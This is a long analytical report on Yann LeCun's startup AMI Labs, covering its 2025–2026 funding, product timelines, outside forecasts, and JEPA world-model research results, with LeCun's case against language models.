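On 18 December 2025, LeCun confirmed that AMI Labs was his startup and that he would be executive chairman, with Alexandre LeBrun as chief executive (Bort, 2025, *Yann LeCun confirms his new ‘world model’ startup, reportedly seeks $5B+ valuation*). LeBrun had sold an earlier startup, Wit.ai, to Facebook and then worked there under LeCun. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* describes the split as intentional, with LeCun setting the long-term scientific direction and leaving daily management to LeBrun. LeBrun is therefore responsible for delivering products, although LeCun makes most of the public forecasts.

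In the announcement quoted by Fortune (2025), LeCun presented the company as a continuation of his research at FAIR and New York University. It would pursue the four abilities he had listed at Davos in January 2025: understanding the physical world, memory, reasoning and complex planning.

LeBrun came from Nabla, a French company whose software writes up doctors' consultations. Nabla supported his move in exchange for preferential access to AMI's future technology, which it hopes to use to build healthcare systems that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify. He stayed on as Nabla's chairman, and Brian Manning later became its chief executive. The deal gave AMI a customer before it had a model, but it is weak evidence of outside demand because LeBrun was leaving the top job at Nabla for the top job at AMI. It is also not obvious what a model that learns from video would add to Nabla's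 note-writing software.

The money arrived in March. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that AMI, not yet three months old, had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Adding the cash made the company worth $4.53 billion, of which the new investors owned

$$\frac{1.03}{3.5+1.03}\approx 23\%.$$

In January the press had reported a smaller target of $500 million at about the same valuation, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch in *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. The existing owners would have given up about 12.5% of the company at that target. They instead gave up nearly twice as much for twice the cash, which was sensible if they expected to go years without sales.

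The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory* records that in December 2025 the company created a class of preference shares with ten times the usual voting rights. Someone who held 10% of a company in such shares would outvote everyone else by 100 votes to 90 if the other shares were ordinary. Founders usually hold shares of this kind, and if AMI's founders do, investors can't easily force them to release a product early.

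### The promises

LeCun first indicated a schedule when he announced the funding. He said AMI would release its first models "quickly", though he didn't expect most people to notice, according to WIRED's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI That Understands the Physical World*. The company would begin with partners such as Toyota and Samsung and then learn to apply its technology more widely. Eventually it would build a "universal world model", the basis for a generally intelligent system that could help a company in any industry. He gave no year for the first models or for the universal world model.

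One of his examples was a world model of an aircraft engine, which a manufacturer could use to cut emissions or improve reliability. An engine is a much easier target than a household robot because its sensors and controls are known and its parts stay in the same arrangement from one flight to the next. A useful engine model would have to predict the effects of actions, the second of the 2022 milestones, but engineers could choose its goals. AMI could therefore succeed in industry without making progress on the configurator.

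LeCun told Reuters much the same about customers, in an interview published by The Express Tribune as *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (2026). He said manufacturers, carmakers, aerospace firms and drug companies would come first, and domestic robots later. He was also talking with Meta, which had not invested, about its smart glasses, which he called "probably one of the shorter-term potential applications". He told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that industrial partnerships would start only in the coming months (Knees and Holtermann, *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, 2026).

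LeCun's most specific statement came in July, when, according to FutureSearch, he told the BBC that AMI would spend the rest of the year refining its model and hoped to see industrial use in 2027. The 2027 date is a hope rather than a forecast, and "industrial use" could mean anything from a trial on one production line to software in thousands of factories.

Weaker evidence suggests that AMI expects to have no saleable product for about five years, or until early 2031. FutureSearch's *When will AMI Labs first make a product* (2026) cites an April article on the trade site AI News for this claim. The WIRED and Reuters articles from March don't include the figure. Brown University reported that LeCun mentioned five years in his lecture on 1 April, but as the minimum time in which researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path. Someone retelling the lecture could have turned that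 into a product date, although the company may well have given both estimates.

If the five-year figure is genuine, it doesn't contradict the hope for 2027, because a partner can test a model in its own factory years before anyone else can buy it.

| Said | Promise | Due | Reported by | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nabla gets first access to the models | no date | Fortune | exclusive healthcare partnership announced in spring 2026 |
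| March 2026 | first models | "quickly" | WIRED | research models in October, no supported release |
| March 2026 | industrial partnerships begin | "in the coming months" | Knees and Holtermann | non-binding agreements with G42 |
| April 2026 | no saleable product for about five years | early 2031 | FutureSearch | consistent so far |
| July 2026 | refine the model | end of 2026 | FutureSearch | no public model to check |
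| July 2026 | industrial use, as a hope | 2027 | FutureSearch | not yet due |

### What came out in the first year

By mid-November 2026, AMI had released no product, hosted model or developer API. In September, Michael Rabbat, a co-founder and the company's vice-president for world models, told a conference panel that AMI was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans publicly. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that even Physicl, which supplies data for world models, knows little about how its customers will use that data.

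Rabbat's remark is consistent with the July schedule, since a company that plans to refine its model until December should still be building in September, but it would be equally consistent with the work being a year behind.

AMI's visible output in its first year was research. For most of that year, papers by its staff still listed previous employers such as Meta, so it is hard to say how much of the work belongs to the company. H-JEPA, a paper on hierarchical planning, the fourth milestone, is more clearly AMI's work. Five researchers, who all gave AMI as their affiliation, published it on 5 October. The lead author, Wancong Zhang, is a doctoral student at New York University who had joined AMI as an intern in May. The team also publicly released the code and 93 checkpoints (saved copies of trained networks).

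RoboJEPA, which applies the architecture to several kinds of robot, appeared on the same day. The French Tech Journal also lists LeVJEPA (on learning from video), LpWorldModel (on sparser representations), and an open-source platform for building and testing world models that AMI's Quentin Le Lidec helped create. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study at the end of October comparing a small model with a language model 660 times its size. Recent papers identify Balestriero as an AMI researcher.

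The October checkpoints came out almost seven months after the WIRED interview, and most people didn't notice them, as LeCun had predicted. They belong to a research paper, and AMI doesn't support them as a product customers could rely on, so FutureSearch doesn't count them as a release. A researcher who wants to build on AMI's work would probably say that LeCun kept his promise to release models quickly, but a factory manager would still be waiting for a supported product.

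AMI has made less commercial progress. It signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi, to explore physical and industrial AI. AMI has also filed at least eleven trademark applications in France, which cost little and don't commit it to a particular plan.

A year without a product isn't unusual for a laboratory of this kind. World Labs, a rival founded by Fei-Fei Li, and Thinking Machines, another AI startup, took 10 to 15 months to ship their first products, by FutureSearch's count. AMI reached twelve months in December 2026. World Labs also had an easier route to customers. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced the company's newest model on 1 September, with early access on request. The model generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes that a designer can use immediately, whereas a customer can't use a JEPA's output until someone connects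 it to a robot, a machine or another program.

### FutureSearch's forecasts

The most detailed outside forecast of AMI's progress is FutureSearch's, from August 2026. FutureSearch estimated a median date of May 2028 for AMI's first public product, model or API, with an 80% chance of a release between March 2027 and January 2031. It also gave AMI a 15% chance of beating the leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028.

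The range is wide because the evidence conflicts. LeCun had promised models quickly and industrial use in 2027, and under him FAIR had routinely published trained models alongside its papers. If AMI kept that habit, a release could come early. But by August FutureSearch had seen only theory papers from the company, and an exclusive arrangement with Nabla could produce working systems for years without any public release. FutureSearch cited Safe Superintelligence, a startup known for saying almost nothing about its work, as an example of how AMI could take until 2031.

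By mid-November FutureSearch had moved the median four months later, to 1 September 2028. It gave a 10% chance of a release by 30 April 2027, 25% by 15 November 2027, 75% by 1 December 2029 and 90% by 30 June 2031. The three months that had passed explain little of the change, because the August forecast had given only about a 10% chance of a release before March 2027. FutureSearch said it moved the date because rival laboratories might be slow to bring products to market, which would put less pressure on AMI.

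In August, FutureSearch treated FAIR's habit of releasing trained models as a reason to expect an early date. It is therefore odd that the median moved later after AMI's researchers released trained models with H-JEPA in October. FutureSearch took the release as a sign that AMI was willing to share its work, but evidently gave more weight to the commercial argument. Someone who thinks a research group's habits predict its behaviour better than its rivals' delays do might reasonably keep the May date.

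The 15% is low mainly because AMI must release a system, compare it with leading language models and not just other world models, and win on a test that is widely recognised or independently checked. LeBrun had also told TechCrunch in July that world models complement language models and don't replace them, so FutureSearch doubted that he would prioritise a public contest.

Set beside the release dates, though, the figure is less dismissive than it looks. If the August probabilities rise steadily between the stated dates, the chance of a public release by the end of 2027 is about 37%. A 15% chance of winning then implies that AMI would beat the language models about two times in five if it released something in time:

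$$\frac{0.15}{0.37}\approx 0.41.$$

With the November dates, the chance of a release by then falls to about 29%. If AMI's chance of winning stayed at 15%, its implied odds of winning given a release would be about even. This assumes that AMI can't win with a research model that FutureSearch wouldn't count as a release. If it can, the implied odds are lower.

FutureSearch also overstated the case when it wrote that existing world models, including V-JEPA, had shown qualitative progress but no head-to-head wins. V-JEPA did far better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the original IntPhys test. Meta's own researchers ran that comparison, and Flash was not Google's strongest model, so the comparison wouldn't have met FutureSearch's conditions. Still, the result suggests that AMI's best chance lies in a test of physical prediction, which is also where FutureSearch put most of its 15%.

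FutureSearch ranked AMI last on every measure in its comparison of new AI laboratories, and acknowledged that this might be mainly because "I believe in LLMs and LeCun does not". That belief should affect the 15% figure more than the release date, which depends largely on how a well-funded research group chooses to publish.

In August, LeCun became a partner in 224 Ventures, a new firm that invests in AI startups, while remaining AMI's chairman. In its forecast, FutureSearch counted this as only a mild risk to the schedule because LeBrun was already running the company day to day.

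### How money can move a date

Raising money gives founders a reason to name early dates. Suppose an investor wants a return of 25% a year on shares bought when AMI was worth $4.53 billion, and the company raises no more money. To satisfy that investor, it must be worth

$$4.53\times1.25^{5}\approx \$13.8\text{ billion after five years, or}\quad 4.53\times1.25^{10}\approx \$42.2\text{ billion after ten.}$$

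The later date triples the success the company needs, so a founder who believes in ten years has an incentive to mention five.

But AMI also benefits from long timelines, because its case to investors depends on language models not reaching human-level AI soon. If they did so in 2028, a laboratory that planned to sell its first product in 2031 would have little left to sell. LeCun told WIRED that the idea of language models reaching that level was "complete nonsense". He had said similar things for years before he had a company, so the funding didn't create the opinion, though it does give him a financial reason to keep it. The forecast that would suit AMI best is that language models never reach human-level AI and world models do in perhaps five to ten years, which is soon enough to attract investors and late enough to justify not having products yet. LeCun's best case of November 2024 was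 close to that, but he gave it a year before he left Meta.

There is little sign that fundraising pulled LeCun's dates forward, though any effect should be visible around the turn of 2026. In December, days before he confirmed the company, he still thought an unseen obstacle very likely. In February, before the round was announced, he gave the answer about superintelligence that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. Three weeks after announcing the money, he ruled out human-level AI within five years even in the best case. The only report from those months that looks like a sales pitch is the unsigned summary of his January interview at Davos. It gives human-level AI within ten years and mentions no obstacles, but it may have left them out.

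The dates LeCun gave publicly didn't get closer after he left Meta, although he had told Mark Zuckerberg that he could do the work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta". This is some evidence that investors' money hasn't made him more optimistic in public. He could have told investors something different in private.

The money has probably had more influence on the company's product dates, with some effects favoring later dates and others earlier ones. Patient capital allows later dates because a company that doesn't need new investors doesn't need to impress them with a deadline. If AMI spread its $1.03 billion over five years, it could spend about $206 million a year. That is around $4 million per person, including computing, for a team of 50, the upper end of FutureSearch's estimate of its size. FutureSearch thinks there is roughly an even chance that AMI won't set a new share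 price through another funding round by the end of 2027.

Some of AMI's investors may want results sooner. Sacra, which researches private companies, lists Toyota Ventures and Samsung among AMI's backers, and LeCun has named Toyota and Samsung as early partners. A carmaker can accept a long wait for human-level AI and still want a working trial in one of its plants next year. That may be why LeCun speaks of industrial use in 2027 while putting human-level AI much further away.

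Secrecy makes the dates harder to judge. According to ClawBeat's summary, TechCrunch says world-model companies are silent because they don't want to attract competitors while still at an early stage. Silence would also protect AMI from embarrassment if its model didn't work.

AMI hopes to see industrial use by the end of 2027. In December 2025, LeCun allowed two years for significant progress on world models and planning, so that deadline falls in the same month. The test would be fairer if AMI said in advance which partner would use the model, for what job, and what the partner's existing software already achieves. If the first trial stays private, AMI could report that it had met its date, and nobody outside the two companies could tell whether the model was useful.

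## Late 2025 and 2026: research results measured against the milestones

LeCun allowed two years for significant progress on world models and planning, and nearly half of that time has passed. Researchers can now train JEPAs with a much simpler method, and a robot arm can move a cup across a table without the intermediate pictures that V-JEPA 2-AC needed. But most of the new results come from small simulated tasks, and success rates often drop by more than half when a colour or shape changes.

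### How LeJEPA prevents collapse

In November 2025 Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, introduced SIGReg, the bell-curve penalty that LeWorldModel later used. Its target is an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points that spreads equally in every direction and looks like a bell curve when projected onto any line. When SIGReg projects a batch of $N$ representations onto a random line, giving the values $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the penalty is

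$$T=N\int\Big|\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{itx_j}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 e^{-t^2/2}\,dt.$$

Each $e^{itx_j}$ is a point on a circle of radius 1. If the encoder has collapsed, all $N$ points coincide, so their average stays at distance 1 from the centre for every $t$. If the values follow a bell curve, the points spread around the circle as $t$ grows, and the average's distance from the centre shrinks as $e^{-t^2/2}$. With a batch of 128, the penalty is at least 52 for a collapsed encoder and about 1 for a true bell curve, because of sampling noise. Multiplying every representation by 0.1 also raises the penalty, so shrinking them is no longer a useful shortcut.

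SIGReg also catches defects that the older VICReg penalty misses. Suppose the representations form the letter X, with half the points on each diagonal. Both coordinates can follow bell curves and be uncorrelated, which satisfies VICReg. But projecting the points onto one diagonal puts half of them at exactly zero, which no bell curve does. Balestriero and LeCun hid such an X in two of 512 dimensions, and SIGReg removed it using only 16 random lines at a time. That was enough because the method draws new lines at every step.

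The paper proves that an isotropic Gaussian is the best distribution for a representation when its future use is unknown. Suppose two features have a total variance of 2, and a user fits a linear formula to them. The uncertainty in the fitted weights is proportional to the sum of one over each variance. If both variances are 1, the sum is 2. If they are 1.9 and 0.1, it is about 10.5, so the weights are roughly five times as uncertain. But a robot's designers usually know something about its tasks, such as that a cup's position matters more than the colour of the table, so an isotropic Gaussian may not be the best distribution for planning.

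The LeJEPA experiments used still images and included no actions or planning. About 50 network designs, trained on ten categories of ImageNet, all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy. On the full ImageNet, the best result was 79%, about the same as I-JEPA's 79.3% in 2023. The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and its loss fell smoothly during training. LeJEPA's main advantage is its simplicity. It needs no slowly updated second encoder, and its training loss correlates about 85% with later accuracy, so engineers can compare training runs without labelled data.

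A year later, Das and Chaudhari (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg doesn't produce its target distribution, an isotropic Gaussian, in practice. In that distribution, the length of a representation is independent of its direction, but LeJEPA's prediction loss makes the two dependent. They replaced SIGReg with a penalty that controls length and direction separately, and matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. The findings cast more doubt on the theory than on the method, since LeJEPA evidently works without producing the distribution that the proof supports.

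### A proof that planning can work, and when it applies

In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) called two late-May preprints, both with LeCun as an author, the "sharpest technical test yet" of his approach. One proves that LeJEPA can recover the true state of the world, and the other shows that current world models fail under small changes.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives the proof. Suppose a list of numbers $z$ describes the true state of a scene, such as the joint angles of a robot arm. A camera turns $z$ into an image, and the encoder turns the image into a representation $h(z)$. If $h$ only rotates $z$, all distances stay the same, and a planner that minimises distance to the goal finds the same plan as it would with the true state.

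Klindt and colleagues proved that LeJEPA's training objective leads to such a rotation (or a mirror image of one) when the numbers in $z$ are independent, follow bell curves and change over time according to

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh bell-curve noise and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The proof splits each component of $h$ into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts. From one moment to the next, the linear part has correlation $\rho$, the quadratic part $\rho^2$ and the cubic part $\rho^3$. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a purely linear component has correlation 0.9, while one with 20% of its variance in the quadratic part has $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.81=0.882$. The prediction loss favours the highest correlation, so the best encoder is linear, and the Gaussian target then rules out stretching.

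The paper also proves that, within the class of worlds it studies, the bell curve is the only distribution that gives this guarantee. The proofs were checked with the proof checker Lean, taking some standard results as given.

Real movement doesn't follow these rules closely. The researchers trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. The joint angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the representation when the researchers drew them from a bell curve, but never more than 50% when the angles came from recordings of a trained controller moving the arm towards goals. With consecutive frames, the representation contained a fair amount of linear information about one joint and almost none about the other.

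Klindt and colleagues recommend training on nearly random movement, because a controller with a goal visits some positions much more often than others. Such data is easy to collect in a simulator but slow and potentially expensive to collect with a real arm. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from people carrying out tasks, the kind of data that violates the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also covers only the encoder, so a planner would still have to learn what its actions do.

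### Short plans in simulated worlds

Much of the recent planning research starts from *DINO-WM* (2024), which LeCun co-wrote. It keeps the DINOv2 image encoder frozen and trains only a predictor, so collapse can't occur. The researchers tested it in six environments, including Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a given position and angle.

In December 2025, Basile Terver, LeCun and three colleagues published a study of what makes this kind of planning succeed. A later planning paper, *CriticJEPA* (2026), lists it as a 2026 article in Transactions on Machine Learning Research. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, the study found that the key was combining actions as an input with prediction in representation space. The need for actions as an input is almost unavoidable, because a planner can't compare actions that its model ignores. The finding about representation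 space supports LeCun's position, though he helped write the study.

LeWorldModel, from March 2026, learns its own encoder. Maes and colleagues report that it finishes a plan in under a second, about 48 times as fast as DINO-WM. On Push-T it reached the goal in 96% of trials, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM, the earlier method with six weights to tune. The tests used 50 starting positions, so the lead over DINO-WM was two positions. Each goal came from 25 time steps later in a recorded demonstration, and the plans covered the same 25 steps.

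LeWorldModel did worse than both rivals on the simplest task, in which an agent walks between two rooms. A simple probe could still recover the agent's position from the representation almost perfectly, so the encoder had kept the necessary information. The researchers suspect that SIGReg works badly when it has to spread a two-number position across a representation of 192 numbers. In another task, where a simulated arm moves a cube, the representation contained the cube's position but almost nothing about its rotation, and a robot needs both kinds of information to insert a plug.

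The method has only one weight to tune, but its results still depend on other choices. The researchers randomly switched off 10% of the predictor's connections during training, a standard precaution called dropout. Without it, the success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 78%. A smaller predictor reached 81% and a larger one 87%.

In the second late-May preprint, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, compared several methods on a common software platform. These are the success rates on goals similar to the training data:

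| Method | How it works | Push-T | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | JEPA with its own encoder | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM | predictor on a frozen encoder | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | JEPA with its own encoder | 78% | 62% |
| GCBC | imitates demonstrations | 75% | 84% |
| TD-MPC2 | learns from rewards | 12% | 4% |

GCBC has no world model, but on the cube-moving task it beat both JEPAs with their own encoders and came within two points of DINO-WM. When many demonstrations show almost the same task, copying them can work as well as planning. TD-MPC2 normally collects its own experience during training, so being limited to fixed recordings put it at a disadvantage.

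Small changes to the task caused large failures, although a world model should be most useful in new situations. In a separate Push-T test with no changes, LeWorldModel succeeded in 50.8% of trials, presumably a low rate because the starting positions and goals were harder. Its success rate fell to 6% when the background colour changed and 12% when the block's shape changed. DINO-WM fell from 20% to 10% and 8%, respectively. The one clear exception was PLDM, which did no worse when the agent's shape changed.

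The researchers also found that successful and failed plans had similar prediction errors, even far from the training data. Lower prediction error is therefore weak evidence of better planning, which makes progress harder to judge without running the planner.

Other researchers have traced some failures to what the representation leaves out or how it measures distance. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, argue that LeWorldModel's planning score may not reflect how close an object is to its goal. They reshaped the representation, which improved success in manipulation and navigation. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* found the same kind of defect in its task with tipped cups.

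*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a related failure, "physical representation laziness", in which SIGReg prevents collapse but the encoder still omits physical facts that the planner needs. Adding physical measurements to the network's training improved planning, especially when data were scarce. A simulator can supply those measurements, but ordinary video doesn't contain them, so the remedy gives up part of the original aim of learning from observation alone.

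### Planning at several timescales

The biggest advance of 2026 was in hierarchical planning, for which LeCun had no method in 2022. In April, researchers at Meta and three academic institutions published *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*. Their system, HWM, adds a second predictor that works in longer steps. For the robot experiments, they trained this predictor on segments of up to four seconds. An encoder compresses the small movements in each segment into four numbers, which form one long "action". The upper planner searches for a sequence of long actions that reaches the goal. The lower planner then uses the state predicted after the first long action as its sub-goal.

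The upper planner can predict a whole trip to the cup and back, so it can accept a first step that temporarily increases the distance to the goal. This solves the problem that made extra pictures necessary in V-JEPA 2.

The researchers tested HWM on a real Franka arm, with one picture of the finished scene as the goal. They also added the second level to DINO-WM and PLDM in simulation. In each row of this table, both planners use the same type of low-level world model:

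| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot: pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 70% |
| Robot: pick up a box and place it | 0% | 60% |
| Robot: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| New mazes, longest routes | 44% | 83% |

The robot results come from 50 trials with each object and 35 with the drawer. The 70% success rate with the cup is close to the 80% that V-JEPA 2-AC reached when people supplied intermediate goal images, though the two tests differed. Most of the remaining failures were near misses or errors in judging depth.

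Unlike the V-JEPA 2 paper, the study also compared HWM with newer robot models that learn from demonstrations and take instructions in words. The best of these, π0.5-DROID, placed the cup in 68% of trials and the box in 36%. HWM did about as well with the cup and better with the box, after training on about 1/77 as much data. It had the advantage of a picture showing exactly where the object should end up, but such a picture is harder for a user to provide than a sentence.

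HWM uses the same representation at both levels, but LeCun's 2022 paper proposed an H-JEPA with a coarser representation at each higher level. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), AMI's October paper, trains such a hierarchy. Each level has its own encoder and predictor, with SIGReg to prevent collapse, and steps at each higher level are twice as long as those at the level below.

The clearest gain came in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, where a single-level planner reached the goal in 18% of trials and a three-level planner in 73%. The legs move much faster than the body travels, so their future positions are hard to predict over long steps. The upper levels lost most of the information about the legs and kept the robot's location, although nobody had labelled either as important. As a result, the planner could aim for a location without having to match the pose of the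 legs in the goal picture.

Further tests indicated that doing well in the maze required both using the top level's distances and planning in longer steps. Using those distances without the longer steps gave a success rate of only 22%. Planning in longer steps with one shared representation, as HWM does, gave a little over half of H-JEPA's success rate.

The benefit depended on the task and the number of levels. The upper levels discarded detail only when the fastest features changed at least about twice as quickly as the slowest, which they did not in the tasks that involved moving objects. On Push-T, two levels helped but three performed poorly, probably because the recordings were too short. Training three levels requires longer uninterrupted recordings, and only 58% as many examples were available as for a single level. For four levels, the figure was 14%.

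The trip from New York to Paris that LeCun uses as an example takes about 12 hours door to door. If each level doubles the step length, going from one-second steps to a single 12-hour step takes about 15 doublings. Larger jumps between levels would mean fewer levels, but the system would still need a way to learn from events that last hours.

H-JEPA also hasn't yet controlled a real robot. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the Droid recordings, where hierarchy improved the plans in an offline test. They had to add the inverse-dynamics term that Terver's two-room experiment had also needed.

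Other researchers have begun to extend the approach. *Mind the Gap* (2026) attaches a high-level predictor to LeWorldModel and leaves its original representation unchanged.

HWM has made real progress by the test set out for the fourth milestone. It completed tasks that a single-level planner with the same low-level model could not, and it did so without a hand-written list of sub-tasks. The results came only ten months after V-JEPA 2, which supports the more hopeful reading of LeCun's timetable. But the robot tasks take only seconds, and researchers still choose the number of levels and the length of each level's steps.

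### Do models that predict pixels do worse?

V-JEPA 2-AC did better than the video generator Cosmos in a comparison, but the models differed in size and in how many plans they could evaluate. Maes and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with LeWorldModel, training it on Push-T with and without an extra loss for reconstructing the image and keeping the rest of the method the same. The success rate was 96% without reconstruction and 86% with it. The researchers suggest that reconstruction makes the encoder use capacity on visual details that don't matter for control.

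The result supports LeCun's argument only modestly. Success with reconstruction varied by about 7.5 points between training runs, and the task has simple graphics with little irrelevant detail. The effect could be larger in a cluttered kitchen, or it could reverse if the details were useful, as they were when MAE counted objects more accurately than I-JEPA. *From Generation to Simulation* cites a separate study of video models in which the prediction objective, not reconstruction, made representations informative about actions.

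A world model can learn by reconstructing images and still be useful for planning. DreamerV3, which learns partly this way, was one of the two strongest baselines in *DINO-WM*.

*WorldBench* (2026) found that Cosmos and similar video generators tend to produce motion that looks right but has the wrong physical values. On Earth, a dropped ball falls 4.9 metres in its first second. A generated ball that falls only three metres in that time can still speed up smoothly and look convincing, but a robot relying on the video would reach for it in the wrong place. *WorldBench* scores the video itself, so it can't show whether a JEPA, which doesn't generate video, would get the distance right.

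### Uncertainty, memory and choosing goals

HWM, H-JEPA and LeWorldModel all predict a single future for each sequence of actions. H-JEPA can ignore some unpredictable things. In one test, its upper levels kept little information about a second dot that moved around the rooms and occasionally jumped to a random place. A planner can ignore a distraction like this, but not a car that may or may not stop at a junction. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a variational JEPA that predicts a range of futures, but its developers have only analysed it in theory and tested it in toy experiments.

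None of these planners has a lasting memory either. LeWorldModel's predictor uses at most the last three frames, which are five time steps apart. A longer window would include earlier frames but wouldn't provide the lasting record that the milestone requires.

Progress on the configurator is harder to find. HWM and H-JEPA generate their own sub-goals, which is one of the configurator's functions, but a person still chooses the task and supplies an image of the desired result. Neither system adjusts its perception or cost functions when the task changes. The table includes V-JEPA 2's 2025 result on hidden objects because the newer planning papers didn't repeat that test.

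| Milestone | Best result | Setting | Distance still to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from video without collapse | LeJEPA trained about 50 network designs without collapse; V-JEPA 2 scored 56% on IntPhys 2 | still images; realistic computer-generated video | people score 92% on IntPhys 2; one recipe has to work on varied natural video |
| Predicting the effects of actions | HWM placed a cup in 70% of trials and a box in 60% | real robot arm, one goal picture | many more objects and places; in simulation, a new background colour cut LeWorldModel's success from 51% to 6% |
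| Handling uncertainty | variational JEPA predicts several futures | theory and toy experiments | plausible alternatives in real scenes, and a planner that uses them |
| Hierarchical planning | HWM raised cup placement from 0% to 70%; H-JEPA raised maze success from 18% to 73% | real robot; simulation | tasks lasting minutes or hours, with levels the machine chooses itself |
| Lasting memory | no lasting store in these planners; LeWorldModel uses up to three frames | simulation | recording a change and using it long afterwards |
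| A configurator that sets goals | no configurator in these planners; HWM and H-JEPA generate sub-goals only | a person supplies the final goal | breaking up an unfamiliar task and adjusting perception, predictions and costs to suit it |

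## 2026: language-model progress and the claim that a new paradigm is needed

LeCun's dates depend on progress in world models because he expects language models to stall before they reach human level. If he is wrong, they could reach it while AMI is still refining its first model, and his dates would be too late however well JEPAs perform.

LeCun repeated throughout 2026 that a new paradigm was needed. At Brown University in April, he said that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS", the university reported. In July he told a Paris conference that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, according to Dina. In September he advised researchers at ECCV, a computer-vision conference, to stop working on language models, according to 雷峰网's edited translation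 of his talk, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026). By December, AI systems had settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

### Counting bytes

LeCun's main argument is still the comparison between a language model's training text and what a four-year-old has seen. At ECCV he explained where the two totals come from. The public text on the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens, at two or three bytes each. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second, so two eyes deliver two megabytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. (雷峰网 prints 60,000, but four years contain only about 35,000 hours.) The totals are

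$$30\times10^{12}\times3=0.9\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes of text},\qquad 16{,}000\times3600\times2\times10^{6}\approx1.15\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes of vision}.$$

LeCun estimates that a person would need about 400,000 years to read that much text. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, a claim 凤凰网 reported again on 30 November.

The totals used to be much further apart. In March 2024, LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a model trained on $2\times10^{13}$ bytes of text and that a four-year-old had seen about $10^{15}$ bytes, 50 times as much. He has since raised his figure for text by a factor of 4.5 and cut his estimate of the optic nerves' data rate from 20 megabytes a second to two. The ratio is now about 1.3, but his conclusion hasn't changed, so it evidently doesn't depend much on the ratio.

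The child's total also depends on where the data is measured. LeCun noted at ECCV that the retina has 60 to 100 million light-sensitive cells, which compress their signals before sending them down the optic nerve. Counting one byte per second for each of these cells would make the total 60 to 100 times larger.

Even an accurate byte count is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Much of what a child sees is repetition, and a small amount of data can teach a great deal. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and played 4.9 million games against itself. Each result, a win or a loss, takes one bit, so all the results fit into about 0.6 megabytes. The program then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

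The development of children who are blind from birth also weakens the argument, because they receive none of those $10^{14}$ bytes and still develop human intelligence. Their case shows that the amount of video isn't what matters, but not that text would be enough, because they learn from touch, sound and their own movements.

Fridman objected that language is already compressed. "The cup fell off the table and broke" takes about 37 bytes, while three seconds of watching it happen take six million. But the video shows how fast the cup fell and where the pieces went, which a robot sweeping the floor would need to know. LeCun replied that language describes the world only approximately, and that most human knowledge comes from dealing with physical things. His reply is convincing for skills that nobody writes down, such as how firmly to hold an egg. He also said that intelligence has to be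 grounded in some reality, which "could be simulated". If so, a language model might get its grounding from something other than a camera.

### What images and rewards add to text

Even if LeCun is right about text, he could be wrong about the leading AI systems, because their developers also train them on images and then with reinforcement learning.

He objects to the way developers use images. He told Manyika that many researchers had tried to "tokenize the world" by cutting video frames into small squares, turning each square into something like a word, and training a huge model to predict the next few frames. "Frankly, it doesn't work that well," he said. This is his usual objection to predicting pixels, and it applies much less to a model that takes in a picture and answers in words. The weakness of such a model may instead be that it learns to detect only what people tend to write about.

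Training by trial and reward adds information that nobody has written down. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. LeCun told Manyika that this suits some subjects better than others, because "you can run and check" a program or a mathematical proof, but a person has to judge most other answers. The checking program is a small simulated reality of the kind he had allowed for in 2024. By his method of counting, it contributes almost nothing, since a billion pass-or-fail results hold at most 125 megabytes, about a millionth of the size of the training text.

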